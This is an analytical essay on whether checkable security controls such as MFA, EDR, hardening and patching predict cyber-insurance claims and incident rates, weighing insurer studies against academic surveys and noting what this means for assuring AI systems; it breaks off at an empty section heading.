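# Do Checkable Process Controls Predict Incident Rates? Evidence from Cybersecurity and Workplace Safety, and What It Means for AI Assurance

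## What process controls and incident rates are, and why one is used to judge the other

Cyber insurance pays a firm's costs after events such as a data theft or a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's files and demand money. Before selling a policy, an insurer has to judge how likely the applicant is to make a claim. It usually cannot inspect the applicant's network, so it sends a questionnaire. At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), a current American example, is fifteen pages long. Applicants state their revenue, their headcount and how many people's sensitive data they hold. They then answer mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enforce multi-factor authentication on all email and remote access, keep backups offline or with a cloud provider, and have tested their recovery plan in the last year. A senior officer signs the answers, and a misstatement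 gives the insurer grounds to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed.

Safeguards like these are process controls, meaning practices or safeguards whose presence an outsider can check. The insurer cares about the incident rate, which is the number of harmful events divided by exposure (how much there is to attack or to go wrong), but it uses the controls to judge that rate. Workplace inspectors do the same when they review a written safety programme, as do certifiers when they audit a company's procedures. All of them face an opaque system, one whose risk an outsider cannot determine directly from its inner workings.

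At-Bay also asks applicants about losses above $10,000 in the last three years, but a clean record is weak evidence that a single firm is low-risk. A firm with a 2% chance of a claim each year has a 94% chance of going three years without one, while a firm with four times that annual risk, 8%, still has a 78% chance.

### What the controls do

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or a hardware key, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that monitors computers for signs of attack and can block attacks. Logging records activity on a system so staff can notice an intrusion or reconstruct it afterwards. Patching means installing suppliers' fixes for known flaws before attackers exploit them.

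Hardening means applying secure settings to systems, such as replacing factory passwords and switching off unused services. Beazley (2023), another insurer, asks applicants whether they use a hardened baseline configuration across all or substantially all of their devices.

Backups are copies from which a firm can restore its data, and offline copies stay out of reach of an intruder who has taken over the network. Unlike the other controls, backups mostly reduce the cost of an attack and do little to prevent one. A firm with excellent backups might have as many incidents as another firm but much smaller losses. For that reason, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan left backups out when it compared controls with the frequency of claims in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*.

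### Three ways to observe a control

The cheapest way to find out whether a control is in place is self-attestation, the organisation's own statement that it is. For small firms, this is often all an insurer has. For *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance*, Nurse, Axon and colleagues (2020) ran a focus group of twelve insurance professionals. The participants said that assessing so many small clients in detail is impractical and that heavy scrutiny puts customers off.

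Some attestations are wrong. *Firms Say They Limit Admin Rights* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 361 IT and security leaders, 215 of whom said their organisation closely follows least privilege (the rule that each user gets only the access the job needs). Of those 215, 78 also said that employees keep standing administrator rights on their devices. CyberFOX, which sponsored the survey, sells software for managing such rights and has an interest in the result, but the contradiction is between the respondents' own answers.

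Other attestations are true but uninformative. Mott, Turner and colleagues (2023) gathered the views of 96 practitioners through interviews and a workshop for *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place*. One described an insured firm that had the backup procedures its insurer demanded but had not taken a backup for eighteen months. Another had tested a company with EDR on every machine and was able to run Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, on one of its servers, because nobody had switched the EDR from learning mode to blocking mode. The company had answered its insurer correctly, because the insurer asked only whether it had EDR. (At-Bay now offers the answer "Deployed but not actively monitored", though in an optional question.) Attestations about MFA have the same problem. *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) describes a manufacturer that required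 MFA on every account but lost £150,000 because it accepted text-message codes, which an attacker got around.

Rigidly worded questions can also make a firm look worse than it is. A participant in Nurse and colleagues' focus group gave the example of a yes-or-no question about whether the firm runs penetration tests (staged break-ins by hired testers) every quarter. A firm that tests more often may feel obliged to answer no.

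External scans do not rely on the applicant's word. Software probes the firm's internet-facing machines for open entry points and outdated programs. It cannot reach the systems behind those machines, so it cannot show whether backups restore or who holds administrator rights. The findings also lack context. A security consultant told Mott and colleagues that a scanning company had warned the consultant's firm of an extreme ransomware risk because its scanner had found a training network that the firm left open on purpose. According to the consultant, the scanner had missed everything else. Insurers in the same study accepted that false alarms were normal and said they resolved them by talking to the applicant.

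Telemetry is data that a firm's computers, networks and cloud accounts send automatically. It can show a control's coverage, meaning the share of accounts or machines the control actually applies to, and whether EDR is blocking anything. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, report that most insurers still have limited visibility into their clients' internal security, and urge insurers to invest in telemetry. But a forgotten server without monitoring software sends no data, and no sensor records whether a clerk phones to confirm a change of bank details. Clients may also withhold data. Pain and Romanosky mention policyholders' worry that what they share will affect their future price and cover.

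A thorough inspection would avoid much of this, but it costs too much. One incident responder told Mott and colleagues that a consultant would struggle to do a reasonable security assessment for less than £15,000, and that most organisations' insurance policies don't cost much more than that.

### How questions became conditions of cover

*The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a 2006 history, describes how early cyber insurers followed up a detailed application with a top-to-bottom physical and technical analysis of the applicant's security. As more insurers entered the market, competition eroded this practice and insurers relied more on the proposal form.

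*Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) examined 24 publicly available forms from British and American insurers and brokers, dating from 2008 to 2016. It matched each question to two lists of good practice, the international standard ISO/IEC 27002 and the Center for Internet Security's Critical Security Controls. Malware protection came up in 23 forms and backups in 19, but only 5 forms had a question on whether the applicant regularly tests restoring data from backups. None covered the Center's recommendations on keeping an inventory of devices and software or on controlling administrator privileges, although the Center ranks these among the first things an organisation should do.

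Woods and colleagues criticised this as a "check-box" view of security, in which the insurer learns that a control exists but little about how the firm manages it. They were also concerned about adverse selection, because firms that know they are poorly protected have more reason to buy insurance, and an insurer using a form that asks for little detail cannot identify them. Their evidence covers only the first stage of an application, and insurers may have asked harder questions in later interviews or audits. Public forms also do not show how an answer changes the premium.

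Other evidence suggests that the answers often had little effect. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, cite an analysis of American regulatory filings in which 45% of insurers' pricing algorithms took no account of information security. An underwriter interviewed for *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge* (MacColl, 2023) recalled that an applicant with terrible controls could "say no to everything on the application form" and still get a policy.

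MacColl recounts that the broker Aon recorded a 323% rise in ransomware claims among its clients from early 2019 to late 2021, and that cyber insurance became loss-making for many of the largest American insurers. From about 2021, insurers responded by raising prices, reducing coverage and demanding more security. Mott and colleagues found that the most common demands were multi-factor authentication (MFA), endpoint detection and response (EDR), offline backups, regular patching, network segmentation and restricted remote access. Marsh McLennan listed twelve key controls and warned that a firm deficient in any of them was more likely to be refused cover.

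In some policies, a control also became a condition of payment. Criminals hit the City of Hamilton, Ontario, with ransomware in February 2024. The city had not finished rolling out MFA, and its policy excluded losses whose root cause was the absence of MFA, Global News (2025) reported. The insurer refused to pay, and an outside review found the refusal in line with the policy, according to CP24's *Hamilton taxpayers on the hook for full $18.3M cyberattack repair bill* (2025). CHCH, a local broadcaster, put the claim at $5 million, less than the repair bill in CP24's headline.

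### Rates, ratios and how they mislead

Whether such conditions make sense depends on how controls relate to incidents. Suppose an insurer covers 900 firms for a year and knows which of them had EDR at the start.

| | Made a claim | No claim | Total | Claim frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With EDR | 18 | 582 | 600 | 3% |
| Without EDR | 18 | 282 | 300 | 6% |

Claim frequency is the number of claims per insured firm per year. It is narrower than the incident rate because firms absorb small losses themselves and some incidents fall outside the policy. Relative risk is the ratio of two such rates. Here it is 6% divided by 3%, or 2, so firms without EDR were twice as likely to claim. Marsh McLennan's "signal strength" is a ratio of this kind, with the rate for firms that lack the control in the numerator, so a figure above 1 means that firms with the control claimed less often. The estimate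 of 2 is imprecise because there were only 36 claims in all, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.8.

Even a precise ratio would not show that EDR prevented anything. Suppose that 600 of the firms are well run and 300 badly run, and that well-run firms claim at a rate of 2% and badly run ones at 8%, whether or not they have EDR. If 500 of the well-run firms and 100 of the badly run ones have EDR, the firms with EDR make 10 + 8 = 18 claims and the firms without it make 2 + 16 = 18. These are the numbers in the table, even though EDR has no effect in this example. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here general competence, affects both the control and the incidents. Confounding can also make a control look less effective than it is, since a large firm may have more controls and attract more attacks.

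Certification creates a similar problem. If a certifier approves only the 600 well-run firms, certified firms will have a 2% claim rate and the rest 8%, a fourfold gap, even if certification changed nobody's behaviour. This gap is a selection effect because it existed before certification. Researchers can look for selection effects by checking the same firms' records from the years before they applied.

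Reverse causation means that incidents lead firms to adopt controls. Suppose 9 of the 18 firms without EDR that had a claim buy it straight afterwards, and a researcher asks about EDR only at the end of the year. The group with EDR now has 27 claims among 609 firms (4.4%), and the group without has 9 among 291 (3.1%). The relative risk has dropped from 2 to 0.7, so EDR looks harmful. This problem may affect a survey cited by Mott and colleagues, in which 89% of recent ransomware victims had cyber insurance, against 70% of other organisations. Victims may have bought insurance after the attack, but criminals may also prefer insured targets, or firms that knew they were vulnerable may have bought it beforehand. The survey could not separate these explanations.

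### Prediction, causation and substitution

Asking whether controls work can therefore mean asking whether a control predicts fewer incidents, whether it causes fewer incidents, or whether checking it can replace looking at outcomes. Which question matters to people who rely on controls depends on what they are trying to do.

An insurer only needs to predict claims to set prices. If the average claim costs £100,000, the table implies an expected yearly cost of £3,000 for a firm with EDR and £6,000 for a firm without. Those figures would be right on average even if the software did nothing, as long as the same sorts of firms kept buying it.

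A regulator considering making EDR compulsory needs to know whether it reduces claims. If EDR caused the whole difference in the table, requiring it would cut claims from the 300 firms without it from 18 a year to 9. In the confounded version, those firms would still make 18 claims a year and would also have paid for the software. Causation became more important to insurers too when they made controls a condition of cover, because firms then began installing MFA to get a policy. Claims from those firms fall only to the extent that MFA itself stops attacks.

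Someone certifying an AI system, perhaps based on the developer's published safety framework, needs process controls to substitute for incident rates. This seems to me the hardest of the three to establish.

The certifier has to decide whether a particular system is safe enough, not whether systems with good controls do better on average. In the invented example, 500 of the 600 firms with EDR have a 2% risk and the other 100 have an 8% risk, and checking for EDR doesn't show which group a firm is in. An insurer can tolerate this because overcharging some clients and undercharging others evens out across the pool, but a certifier judging one system has no pool to average over.

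A relative risk also doesn't show how high the incident rates are. A relative risk of 2 could mean rates of 3% and 6%, or of 30% and 60%, and only a count of actual incidents can show which. *Substitution* therefore requires that somebody has already compared the controls with outcomes, on systems similar enough for the comparison to carry over. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, argues that AI insurers can use hindsight to compress the three decades that cyber insurers spent learning. But cyber insurers learned from claims. The underwriters, claims handlers and breach responders whom Mott and colleagues describe drew their security requirements from incidents they had already dealt with.

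## The insurers' view: firms with certain controls make fewer claims

Insurers and brokers have records of which firms suffered losses, which most security researchers lack. When they match those records with what they know about each firm's defences, they find that firms with certain controls claim less often, in some comparisons less than half as often. The view that controls predict losses rests mainly on these comparisons. It gains some credibility from insurers' financial stake in whether it is right. Pain and Romanosky note that a security vendor's warranty might cover the failure of its own product, whereas an insurer has an interest in reducing all of the client's costs from an incident.

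### Marsh McLennan's 2023 study

In 2023 Marsh McLennan published a ranking of controls by how strongly each was associated with fewer cyber events. It selected questions from its self-assessment questionnaire, which has hundreds, on nine kinds of control that it expected to affect how often attacks succeed. It discarded questions with free-text answers and converted the other answers to yes or no. Most of the questions were already yes-or-no. For multiple-choice questions, it set a minimum answer that counted as a yes. On one question about device management, for example, only firms in the 75% to 100% band counted as a yes.

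It then matched the answers to event records from November 2020 to November 2021. The records came from its American claims and included both paid claims and notices of circumstances, which report incidents that did not cause an insured loss. It calculated each question's signal strength by dividing the event rate among firms that answered no by the rate among firms that answered yes.

Marsh McLennan calculated the ratio for each question separately, ignoring the firm's other controls. Firms tend to have several controls together, so each ratio partly reflects the effect of the others. Marsh McLennan warns readers not to multiply the ratios, and a firm with two controls that each have a ratio of 2 is not necessarily four times safer.

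Hardening had by far the highest signal strength, at 5.58. The question was whether the firm's management tools automatically enforce and reapply approved settings. Managing administrator rights on desktop computers with dedicated software was second, at 2.92. This is a form of privileged access management, which means restricting the accounts that can change a system. An early type of EDR scored 2.23. Patching high-severity flaws within seven days and having a security operations centre, a team that watches for intrusions, each scored 2.19. Sending staff mock phishing emails at least once a year scored 1.76. MFA did not make the top ten. Marsh McLennan called hardening's lead an eye-opener, because most insurers had been naming EDR, MFA and privileged access management as their top three.

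### What lies behind the hardening figure

In the study, 96% of firms had the hardening control, so the 5.58 figure depends on the few that did not. Marsh McLennan does not state the number of firms, the number of events or the margin of error, but it does give the overall event rate for the year, 9.6%, which is enough to reconstruct the proportions.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 960 have the control, 40 do not, and 96 have an event. If firms with the control have events at rate *r* and those without it at 5.58*r*, then 960*r* + 40 × 5.58*r* = 96. That makes *r* about 8.1% and the rate for firms without the control about 45%, which gives about 78 events among the 960 firms and 18 among the 40. If the overall rate were 5% instead of 9.6%, giving 50 events, the comparison would depend on about 9 events among the 40 firms.

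These numbers are small, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.7 to 8.3 if there were 18 events among the 40 firms, and from about 3 to 10.5 if there were 9. But the real sample could have been smaller than 1,000. With 300 firms, the 18 events among 40 firms would shrink to about five among twelve.

There is also reason to expect 5.58 to be too high, because Marsh McLennan compared many questions and reported the ten with the highest ratios. The highest of many imprecise estimates is usually high partly by chance, and estimates are least precise when one of the two groups is tiny.

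Missing settings alone are unlikely to explain the 45% event rate. A firm without something that 96% of its peers have probably lacks other things too, such as enough competent IT staff. An insurer setting a price can still treat a "no" to this question as a sign of higher risk, whatever the cause.

But this warning applies to only 4% of firms. The table below applies the same calculation to three other controls. The adoption rates and signal strengths come from Marsh McLennan, and the event rates are calculated from them, assuming that 9.6% of firms had an event.

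| Control | Firms with it | Signal strength | Event rate with / without | Events per 1,000 firms, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated hardening | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% / 45% | 78 / 18 |
| Managed administrator rights | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% / 12.5% | 15 / 81 |
| Early EDR | 82% | 2.23 | 7.9% / 17.5% | 64 / 32 |
| High-severity patches within a week | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% / 11.0% | 12 / 84 |

Firms with automated hardening had 78 of the 96 events. Even if the ratios were entirely causal, adding hardening at the 40 firms without it would prevent only about 15 events, while managing administrator rights at the 650 firms that don't manage them would prevent about 53. Marsh McLennan advises firms to prioritise the controls with the highest signal strength. That makes sense for one of the 40 firms, but an insurer trying to reduce claims across all its clients would gain more by getting firms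 to manage administrator rights.

Marsh McLennan also used controls to explain differences between industries. It attributed education's event rate of 18.8% to weaker controls. For example, only 63% of education organisations had the early type of EDR, against 82% overall. Based on the figures in the table, that shortfall alone would raise the event rate from 9.6% to about 11.4%. Multiplying the effects of all ten top-ranked controls brings it to about 18%, close to the real figure, but this treats overlapping controls as independent, which Marsh McLennan warns against.

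Marsh McLennan claims more than its method can support. It says that a signal strength above one indicates that the control "decreases the probability of a cyber event", and the headline of its press release launching the study announced a "direct link". The ratios show only a correlation between having the control and having fewer events. Marsh McLennan also gains if clients believe that controls work, because it earns money by arranging insurance and advising on risk, and it planned to use the results in its own loss model.

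The study could also understate the signal. Marsh McLennan does not say whether each firm answered the questionnaire before or after its event, so reverse causation may have lowered some of the ratios.

### The 2025 ranking

A second study, published in August 2025, again compared self-assessments with claims. It used answers from thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). The press release on Marsh McLennan's website, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), ranks incident response planning (deciding in advance who does what after an attack) fifth, behind hardening, EDR, logging and monitoring, and staff training. The copy the company issued through Business Wire leaves out hardening and ranks response planning fourth. A trade magazine article, Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls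 That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), put it at the top of the list, so it is unclear whether hardening kept its lead.

Organisations that regularly rehearsed their response, by talking through a simulated attack or running drills, were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. That equals a signal strength of about 1.15 (1 ÷ 0.87), below the lowest score of 1.56 among the ten controls in the 2023 ranking. The comparison is rough because the 13% describes one practice and may not reflect the whole category.

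Response planning is an unexpected entry on a list of controls for preventing breaches, because it mostly takes effect once an intruder is already inside. Marsh McLennan left it out of the 2023 comparison, along with backups. Tom Reagan, who leads the company's cyber practice, attributes the result to secondary benefits, such as better security behaviour and stronger controls elsewhere. A practised team might also stop an intrusion before it leads to a claim. But firms that rehearse their response are probably well run in other ways, and the 13% difference is small enough that this could explain all of it.

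By 2025 the company had become more careful about causation. Insurance Portal's *cyber security controls to implement to respond quickly to attacks* quotes the company's researchers as saying that basic security practices "correlated highly" with a lower likelihood of incidents, and that organisations "may minimize" their risk by following them.

### Where other studies agree

The evidence extends beyond one broker's questionnaires. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia. To be included, a study had to cover real systems facing real attackers and relate security measures to an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. The review extracted 128 variables, each with a coefficient for its relationship to incidents or their cost. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, Woods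 and Seymour grouped similar variables and looked for those that consistently ranked near the top.

Managing the attack surface (the points where an attacker could try to get in) ranked first, and patch cadence (how quickly a firm applies security fixes) ranked second.

Some of the evidence for attack surface concerns controls, and the rest concerns the size of the firm. The evidence on controls includes Marsh McLennan's hardening figure and an academic study in which the number of open ports (entry points for network traffic) on large companies' networks predicted signs of compromise. On size, Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, found that revenue was the most important predictor of claims. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding tens of security indicators explained only another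 3%. Woods and Seymour also separate size, which they call an irreducible part of the attack surface, from parts a firm can reduce, such as open ports. Attack surface therefore ranks first partly because larger firms are more exposed, and its rank is weaker evidence about the effect of controls than it seems.

The evidence for patching is clearer. Gallagher Re found that patching predicted claims better than any other technical variable it tested. BitSight, which scans companies from outside and sells security scores, studied claims from November 2018 to June 2021 with Marsh McLennan. Patching speed was the second-best predictor, after BitSight's overall score, which includes patching. SecurityScorecard, a competitor, also worked with Marsh McLennan and again ranked patching second, using its own scans. Coalition, an insurer that scans its clients, found that those with even one unresolved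 critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim. Clients running software that its maker no longer patches were 3.69 times as likely to claim, the highest ratio of any variable in Coalition's study.

Scans avoid the problems of self-attestation and cover the parts of a network that an attacker sees first. Woods and Seymour acknowledge that few of the studies could test causation, but argue that correlation backed by technical understanding is a reliable guide. That seems right for patching, since criminals do break in through unpatched flaws.

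The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of studies suggests. Marsh McLennan took part in both scanning studies and published its own, so the three are probably not independent tests. Pain and Romanosky also warn that scanning companies can revise their scores after an incident, which makes the scores less useful for judging future risk. A study that used revised scores would overstate how well the scores available to insurers before an incident predicted it.

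Nearly all the industry studies come from companies with something to sell. Gallagher Re arranges reinsurance, the scanning companies sell scores, and Coalition sells insurance together with security services. None of the studies went through academic peer review, and many leave out details of their methods. Woods and Seymour, both listed as Coalition staff in Pain and Romanosky's report, argue that readers would have more reason to believe healthcare companies' studies if they recommended fresh air and exercise over expensive treatments. They say the top two controls, patching and hardening, are similar because an IT team can carry them out using public guidance. This is a good reason to trust the findings on patching and hardening, but it does not apply to studies in which an insurer recommends a service it sells.

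### Claims data from 2025 and 2026

Insurers that scan their clients can compare individual products as well as general controls. Woods and Seymour cite At-Bay figures in which firms running their own Microsoft Exchange email servers had a claim frequency of 0.19%, against 0.14% for users of Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% for users of Google's. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* ranks Google's customers lowest for the third year running, at 29% below the average for email claims, with Microsoft's cloud customers 13% above it. Three years of the same ranking are better evidence than one, because chance is less likely to explain them. The gap between Google and Microsoft's cloud email seems to have narrowed from a ratio of 2 to about 1.6, if the two reports count claims in the same way. The claim rates were far less stable than the ranking, since the rate for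 Google's customers tripled in a year.

At-Bay found larger differences for virtual private networks (VPNs), which give staff working elsewhere an encrypted connection to the office. Clients using Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as clients with no detectable VPN, and clients with other VPN devices on their own premises were 3.7 times as likely. The dataset covers more than 100,000 policy years (one policy in force for one year) from 2021 to early 2025, according to At-Bay's *VPNs from Cisco and Citrix Riskiest Products for Ransomware* (2025). Some of the firms with no detectable VPN may have had no remote access at all, and so less for an attacker to find.

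Attackers then changed targets. In the second half of 2025, a ransomware group called Akira ran a campaign against devices from another manufacturer, SonicWall. According to At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), one in three of the year's ransomware claims began with a SonicWall device, and VPNs of all makes were the way in for 73% of ransomware attacks with a known entry point, up from 38% in 2023. An insurer that had charged more only for Cisco and Citrix, based on the 2024 figures, would have missed this campaign. An insurer that charged more for every VPN device on a client's premises would have been better prepared. General controls may thus be safer to rely on than rankings of brands, even if the ratios are smaller. (The one-in-three figure is a share of claims and does not show how risky SonicWall devices are. For that, At-Bay would also have to say how many of its clients use them.)

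At-Bay has a commercial interest in some of its conclusions. It sells managed detection and response, a service in which outside specialists monitor a client's computers around the clock, and in an October 2025 announcement it called this the most effective control against ransomware. Its evidence is that 91% of the Akira attacks on SonicWall users in the third quarter of 2025 ended in full encryption, and that every firm that avoided this had a professionally managed service. At-Bay does not say how many of the encrypted firms also had one, so readers cannot calculate a relative risk.

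Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that more security tools and higher spending are not making businesses any safer, and that businesses are now twice as likely to have an incident as five years ago. This rise is compatible with the insurers' view, because incidents can become more common while the difference between firms stays the same. If attackers become twice as successful against everyone, firms with a control might go from 3% to 6% and firms without it from 6% to 12%, and the signal strength is still 2. Coalition also has a reason to call other companies' tools inadequate, because the remedy it offers is its own "Active Insurance", which combines cover with security alerts and incident response.

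Claim rates vary widely between insurers and types of client. Coalition's overall claim frequency in 2025 was 1.54%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The frequency for businesses with more than $100 million in revenue was 5.72%, which is 4.7 times the 1.21% for those with less than $25 million. Only hardening had a higher ratio in Marsh McLennan's 2023 ranking of controls. Chubb's large clients made about 15 claims per 100 policies in 2024 and about 10 in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026). At the 2025 rates, halving the risk would prevent about five claims a year per 100 of Chubb's large clients, but less than one per 100 of Coalition's clients. Chubb's one-year fall of a third is also larger than the difference Marsh McLennan found for rehearsing incident response.

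### Cyber Essentials

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies firms on five controls much like the ones in these rankings: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. Firms need the certificate to bid for some government contracts. The scheme would be a useful test of the insurers' view, because every certified firm is supposed to have all five controls.

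Two studies have estimated what the controls could stop. In the first, Such and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen known software flaws against the networks of four hypothetical firms. Of these flaws, 137 could have affected the firms, and the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. Woods and Seymour consider this far too optimistic. Such and colleagues assumed that firms install patches promptly, and they drew flaws at random, whereas real attackers choose the ones that work best. Only about 5% of known flaws are ever exploited.

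The second study, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), examined real attacks. The researchers obtained 50 incident reports from a company that manages other firms' security, and 45 were detailed enough to use. For each of these, they drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that had to combine for the attack to succeed, and marked every point where a control could have stopped the attack. In one ransomware case, secure configuration could have prevented the attackers' code from running, and access control could have stopped the malware from creating new accounts. The Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped most of the attacks at an early stage. Once attackers had moved further into a network, firms often needed other measures as well, such as backups and monitoring.

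Patching ranked second in Woods and Seymour's review, but it was less prominent in these 45 incidents than in earlier evaluations of the scheme. The incidents came from a single provider, so that provider's mix of clients and attacks may explain the difference.

A fault tree also assumes that each control would have worked as intended. Every firm in the study was a victim, so the results cannot show how often firms with the same controls avoid an attack. Finding that out would require comparing claims by certified and uncertified firms of similar size and ruling out a selection effect.

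### Why insurers still struggle to tell firms apart

Despite this work, insurers "still struggle to precisely differentiate insureds by their level of cyber risk", according to a March 2026 report by Pain and Romanosky for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body. The report aims to promote cyber insurance, so this admission goes against the industry's interest. Pain and Romanosky blame fast-changing threats and incomplete information about clients' internal systems.

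Marsh McLennan's figures suggest a further reason. A signal strength of 2 or 3 is a substantial difference between two groups of firms, but a poor guide to which individual firms will claim. In the reconstruction above, an insurer that rejected every firm without managed administrator rights would avoid 81 of 96 events, but would turn away 650 of its 1,000 applicants, 569 of which would have had no event that year. If it rejected only the firms without automated hardening, it would turn away just 40 applicants, but 78 events would remain.

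Insurers may also be using the weaker of the signals available to them. Pain and Romanosky include an analysis by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who studied American policies sold through a large broker between 2019 and 2022. Firms with past incidents or poor outside security scores were more likely to buy cover. Among firms that wanted insurance, the firms' own questionnaire answers significantly predicted who got it, but size and outside scores did not. Ning suggests that outside scores may predict claims better than the questionnaires, though not every insurer has access to the scores.

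The scores made no meaningful difference to premiums either. Insurers in Ning's data mostly controlled their risk by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large firms.

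## The sceptics' view: controls and incidents often rise together

In insurers' claims records, firms with certain controls have fewer claims. Surveys of firms in general often find no such link, and in some, firms with more controls report more incidents. Sceptics conclude that whether an organisation has ticked the box for a control is a poor guide to its risk.

A large recent study, *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (Jasiak, MacKenzie and Tuvaandorj, 2026), combined two Statistics Canada surveys from 2021, one on firms' use of technology and the other on their security and any incidents. The combined data cover 8,377 enterprises and represent about 180,000. The paper gives the share of firms that reported an incident as 22% in one place and 18% in another. It tested ten kinds of protective technology, including anti-malware software, email security and access controls, and none was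 a statistically significant predictor of incidents, meaning that chance could easily explain any link.

### Sixty variables at once

Jasiak and colleagues had about 60 facts about each firm that might predict an incident, from its industry to its use of a website. An ordinary regression gives every variable a coefficient, and with 60 variables a few will look important by chance. The researchers therefore used the Lasso, a method that fits a model to the data while penalising the total size of the coefficients. If a variable doesn't improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty it adds, its coefficient becomes exactly zero and the variable drops out of the model. To choose the size of the penalty, the software fits the model on nine-tenths of the data, checks its predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth in turn.

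Only four variables remained. One was keeping confidential data in the cloud, and the other three were security practices: password security and two broad categories labelled "cyber information" and "cyber practice". All four had positive coefficients, so firms with these practices were more likely to report an incident.

The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain. Jasiak and colleagues corrected for this by debiasing, which gives all 60 variables an estimate and a margin of error. After the correction, firms with confidential data in the cloud were 6.7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than otherwise similar firms, a statistically clear difference. The estimates for the three security practices were well within the margin of error. Of the ten protective technologies, six were associated with more incidents and four with fewer, about the split expected by chance.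 Firms with no security measures had slightly fewer incidents than the rest, but this difference was also well within the margin of error.

Size and industry mattered more. Large firms were 5.7 percentage points more likely to report an incident than small ones, and firms in mining, utilities and construction were 11.9 points more likely than firms in professional services. Firms with cyber insurance were 4.3 points less likely to report an incident, although the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.07). Insurance doesn't block attacks, so if the difference is real, it may be because insurers had turned away weaker firms.

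The Canadian result is weaker evidence against the insurers' view than it first appears, because the estimates are imprecise. Anti-malware software was associated with an incident rate 3.4 percentage points lower (p = 0.33), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower to 3 points higher. About a fifth of firms reported an incident, so the result is consistent with the software halving the risk or having no effect.

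The effect of the most basic controls is hard to measure because almost every firm has them. *More Security, less Harm?* (von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, 2022) analysed 493 German firms, of which 98.8% had antivirus software and 98.6% had a firewall, so there were very few firms without them for comparison. Firms that have one control also tend to have others. When a model includes ten overlapping controls at once, it is hard to separate their effects, and all ten can look useless even if they work together. Marsh McLennan tested controls one at a time, so a control could look effective only because firms that had it also had others that worked.

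The study is evidence against relying on any one yes-or-no answer. The sample included thousands of firms, so a control that made a large difference wherever firms reported it would probably have stood out, unless nearly every firm had it. Jasiak and colleagues warn that firms may have added security after an incident, and that management quality, which the surveys did not measure, could affect both a firm's security and its technology.

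### How much of the risk is size?

Jasiak and colleagues also scored each firm from 0 to 10 on how many digital technologies it used. Firms with higher scores spent more on security and were less likely to have no security measures, but they were more likely to have had an incident. The correlations are small (0.16 for spending and 0.08 for incidents), but they illustrate a basic difficulty with comparing firms. A firm that does more online has more to protect and gives attackers more targets.

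Web-hosting companies show how strong this effect can be, because they range widely in size and outsiders can scan the sites they host. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) sampled up to 500 websites from each of 1,259 companies that keep many customers' sites on the same servers. They scanned the sites for 15 indicators of security, such as up-to-date software and settings that protect visitors' browsers. They also counted how many of each company's sites appeared on lists of phishing pages and malware in the second half of 2016.

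Company size explained 71% of the variation in these counts. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* credits the security indicators with a further 3%, but that figure is for malware only. For phishing, the indicators raised the total to 76%. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues estimate that security explained 10% of the variation left after size for malware and 19% for phishing.

Even these percentages are a poor guide to how much security matters to one company. The researchers grouped the 15 indicators into four factors according to which tended to occur together. One factor, web application security, mostly reflects whether customers' publishing software and the hosting company's control panels are up to date. According to their model, the best tenth of companies on this factor should have less than a quarter as many phishing incidents as the worst tenth, if they are otherwise alike. Security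 can still explain only 3% more of the total variation in incidents because companies differ far more in size, with the largest hosting about 3,200 times as many sites as the median one.

However, the fourfold figure may be too high. For each kind of software, a site scored 0 for an outdated version, 1 for an up-to-date or hidden version, and 2 for not having the software. A site without a content management system (software such as WordPress for editing web pages) can't be attacked through one, so its top security score reflects lower exposure. Part of the gap between the best and worst companies may therefore come from how many of their customers run simple sites.

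In another of the paper's regressions, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues adjusted only for company size and found that companies with more sites on outdated content management systems had more phishing. When they also adjusted for how many sites used any such system and how many hid the version number, the association reversed, and companies with more outdated sites had less phishing. They concluded that single indicators are unreliable and that researchers should use groups of them as signs of a company's overall effort.

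### How a useful control can look harmful

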